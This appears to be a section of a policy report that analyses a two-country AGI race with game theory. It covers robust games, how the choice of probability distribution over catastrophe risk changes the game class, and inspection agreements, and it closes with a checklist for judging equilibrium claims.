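A government may have to decide long before anyone can measure its payoffs. One approach is to use *robust games*, which Michele Aghassi and Dimitris Bertsimas proposed in 2006. The players know only the range of each uncertain payoff and have no probabilities within it. Each player judges a strategy by its worst expected payoff over these ranges. Aghassi and Bertsimas proved that such a game always has an equilibrium if it has finitely many players and actions and the ranges are bounded.

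The running RAND example had a margin of 12 and a loss of 200 in a catastrophe. Suppose the countries know only that racing adds a risk of between 1 and 20 percent, so c is between 2 and 40. A country that races alone gets 82 − c, which is 42 at worst, while mutual restraint gives it 70 for certain. If its rival races, it gets at worst 30 by racing too and 18 by holding back, so the robust game is a stag hunt. Only the maximum value of c matters, and any maximum above 12 gives the same result. The values in this section's worked examples are invented, and the calculations are this report's own.

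Cautious players may favour racing over restraint, depending on which payoff is uncertain. Suppose instead that c is known to be 14, but coming second could be worth anything from −20 to 40, perhaps because the winner might use AGI to coerce the loser. Mutual restraint gives each country an even chance of coming second, so its worst expected payoff is 40. Racing alone makes second place less likely, so its worst expected payoff is higher, at 50. The game is now a prisoner's dilemma, although it would be a stag hunt if second place were known to be worth 40.

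A range is easier to defend than a single number, but someone still has to choose its endpoints. Real governments may not judge everything by the worst case, so a modeller who wants to predict what they will do would need evidence that they do judge this way.

An outside analyst can also use a range without assuming anything about the players' caution, by checking which claims are true at every point in it. "Both race" is an equilibrium at every c from 2 to 40, but "both hold back" is an equilibrium only when c is at least 12, so the analyst can't claim that it is one without narrowing the range.

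### Putting probabilities on the parameters

The other common approach is to give each value in the range a probability and report how likely each game class is. The results can depend heavily on a choice that seems purely technical, although they look more informative.

If every value of c between 2 and 40 is equally likely (a *uniform* distribution), the probability of a prisoner's dilemma is the share of the range below 12, which is 10/38, or 26 percent. An analyst who doesn't know whether the risk is nearer 1 percent or 10 percent may prefer a *log-uniform* distribution, under which c is as likely to lie between 2 and 4 as between 20 and 40. The probability is then ln(12/2)/ln(40/2), or 60 percent. Another analyst might think of the risk as "one in N", with every N from 5 to 100 equally likely, which covers the same range of risks but gives 88 percent.

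| What is equally likely | Probability of a prisoner's dilemma | Average c |
|---|---|---|
| Every value of c | 26% | 21 |
| Every doubling of c | 60% | 12.7 |
| Every N, if the risk is one in N | 88% | 6.3 |

Each of the three analysts has made an assumption about how likely small risks are compared with large ones, though all could say that they had assumed nothing beyond the range. The game class depends on this assumption. An analyst can ask experts for a full distribution instead of a single best guess, but their answers would still be opinions. It would be better to report the boundary, a risk of 6 percent in this example, along with results for several distributions. Readers with their own view of the risk can then ignore the distributions.

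The percentages also assume that the countries know c and only the analyst doesn't. If the countries share the analyst's uncertainty and care about expected payoffs, they will act on the average c, shown in the last column. With the log-uniform distribution this average is 12.7, just above the margin, so the game is certain to be a stag hunt even though c is more likely than not to be below 12. An analyst has to decide whose uncertainty the distribution describes before interpreting it.

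The probability of a prisoner's dilemma is not the same as the probability of a race in either case. A 26 percent chance of a prisoner's dilemma leaves a 74 percent chance of a stag hunt, in which both countries may still race.

### Advice that holds in several games

Abraham and colleagues recommend verification partly because, in all the games they analyse, a country wants to race if it expects its rival to race. Evidence that the rival is holding back removes this motive. In a stag hunt, that is enough to give the country reason to hold back too. In a prisoner's dilemma, verification helps only if it lets each country make its restraint depend on the other's, through a binding agreement or punishment in later rounds.

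The inspected agreement described earlier, which subtracts 1 from each signatory's payoff, works this way. The table shows the agreement applied to four games from the running example.

| Game | Payoff if both comply | Payoff from undetected cheating | What makes the agreement work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (5% risk) | 69 | 71 | Detecting cheating in time to respond |
| Stag hunt (7% risk) | 69 | 67 | Both countries signing |
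| Chicken (one racer costs 10, two cost 25) | 69 | 71 | Detection, and a penalty other than racing |
| Restraint dominant (each racer adds 7 points of risk) | 69 | 67 | Nothing; both would hold back anyway and save the 1 |

In Chicken, a country that catches its rival cheating gets a payoff 3 higher by continuing to hold back than by racing in response, so its threat to race is not credible. The agreement would need some other penalty, such as trade sanctions. In deadlock, where both countries prefer a joint race to joint restraint, neither would sign.

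Advice to build inspections can still hold when c is very uncertain. If the form of the RAND table is accepted, cheating doesn't pay when the chance of detecting it in time to restore an even race is above 1 − c/12. That threshold is one in six when c is 10 and five in six when c is 2. Inspectors who catch more than five cheats in six in time would therefore make cheating unprofitable at every c from 2 to 40, so nobody would have to find out which value is correct.

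The repeated version of the RAND model gives the same boundary. Suppose both countries hold back until one races, after which both race forever, with equal returns from ordinary AI progress whatever they do. Cheating then benefits a country only if the chance that AGI arrives before its rival notices is above c/12. Faster detection can therefore make up for not knowing c.

An adviser also has to ask whether inspections are worth their cost. Suppose the worst case for inspections, in which the two countries would have held back anyway in every stag hunt, so inspections there achieve nothing. In a prisoner's dilemma, inspections save each country c. The average saving over the whole range is 1.8 with the uniform distribution, 3.3 with the log-uniform one and 3.8 with "one in N". An agreement that costs 1 is therefore worth having in all three cases, even though the analysts disagree widely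 about the game class.

The adviser now needs to estimate instead how much inspections would reduce a government's payoff. The reduction could be much larger than 1 if inspectors learned secrets that helped the rival. Governments could investigate this with trial inspections, though they could not use a trial to learn how much a government values coming first. The advice also still depends on the structure of the RAND table, including its two players.

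### A checklist for reading an equilibrium claim

1. **What kind of claim is it?** The verb often shows this: an outcome *can* happen, *follows if* something holds, *is* a certain game or *will* happen, or someone *should* act.
2. **Whose payoffs are they?** A prediction needs the payoffs as the decision-makers see them, which may differ from the author's own view of the stakes.
3. **Where did each number come from?** The author may have chosen it, taken it from outside or estimated it. An outside figure may answer a different question.
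4. **Which comparison decides the result?** Find the boundary, such as the margin against c, and check whether the evidence can place the real case on one side of it.
5. **What if the structure changes?** Try adding a third developer, an option to sign an agreement, or a danger that grows with the number of racers.
6. **Is there another equilibrium?** If so, look for the author's reason for expecting this one.
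7. **For a prediction, has the method worked before?** Forecasts of similar decisions count for more than a good fit to past data.
8. **For a recommendation, what if the game class is wrong?** Advice that does little harm in the other likely classes needs less evidence than advice that works in only one.
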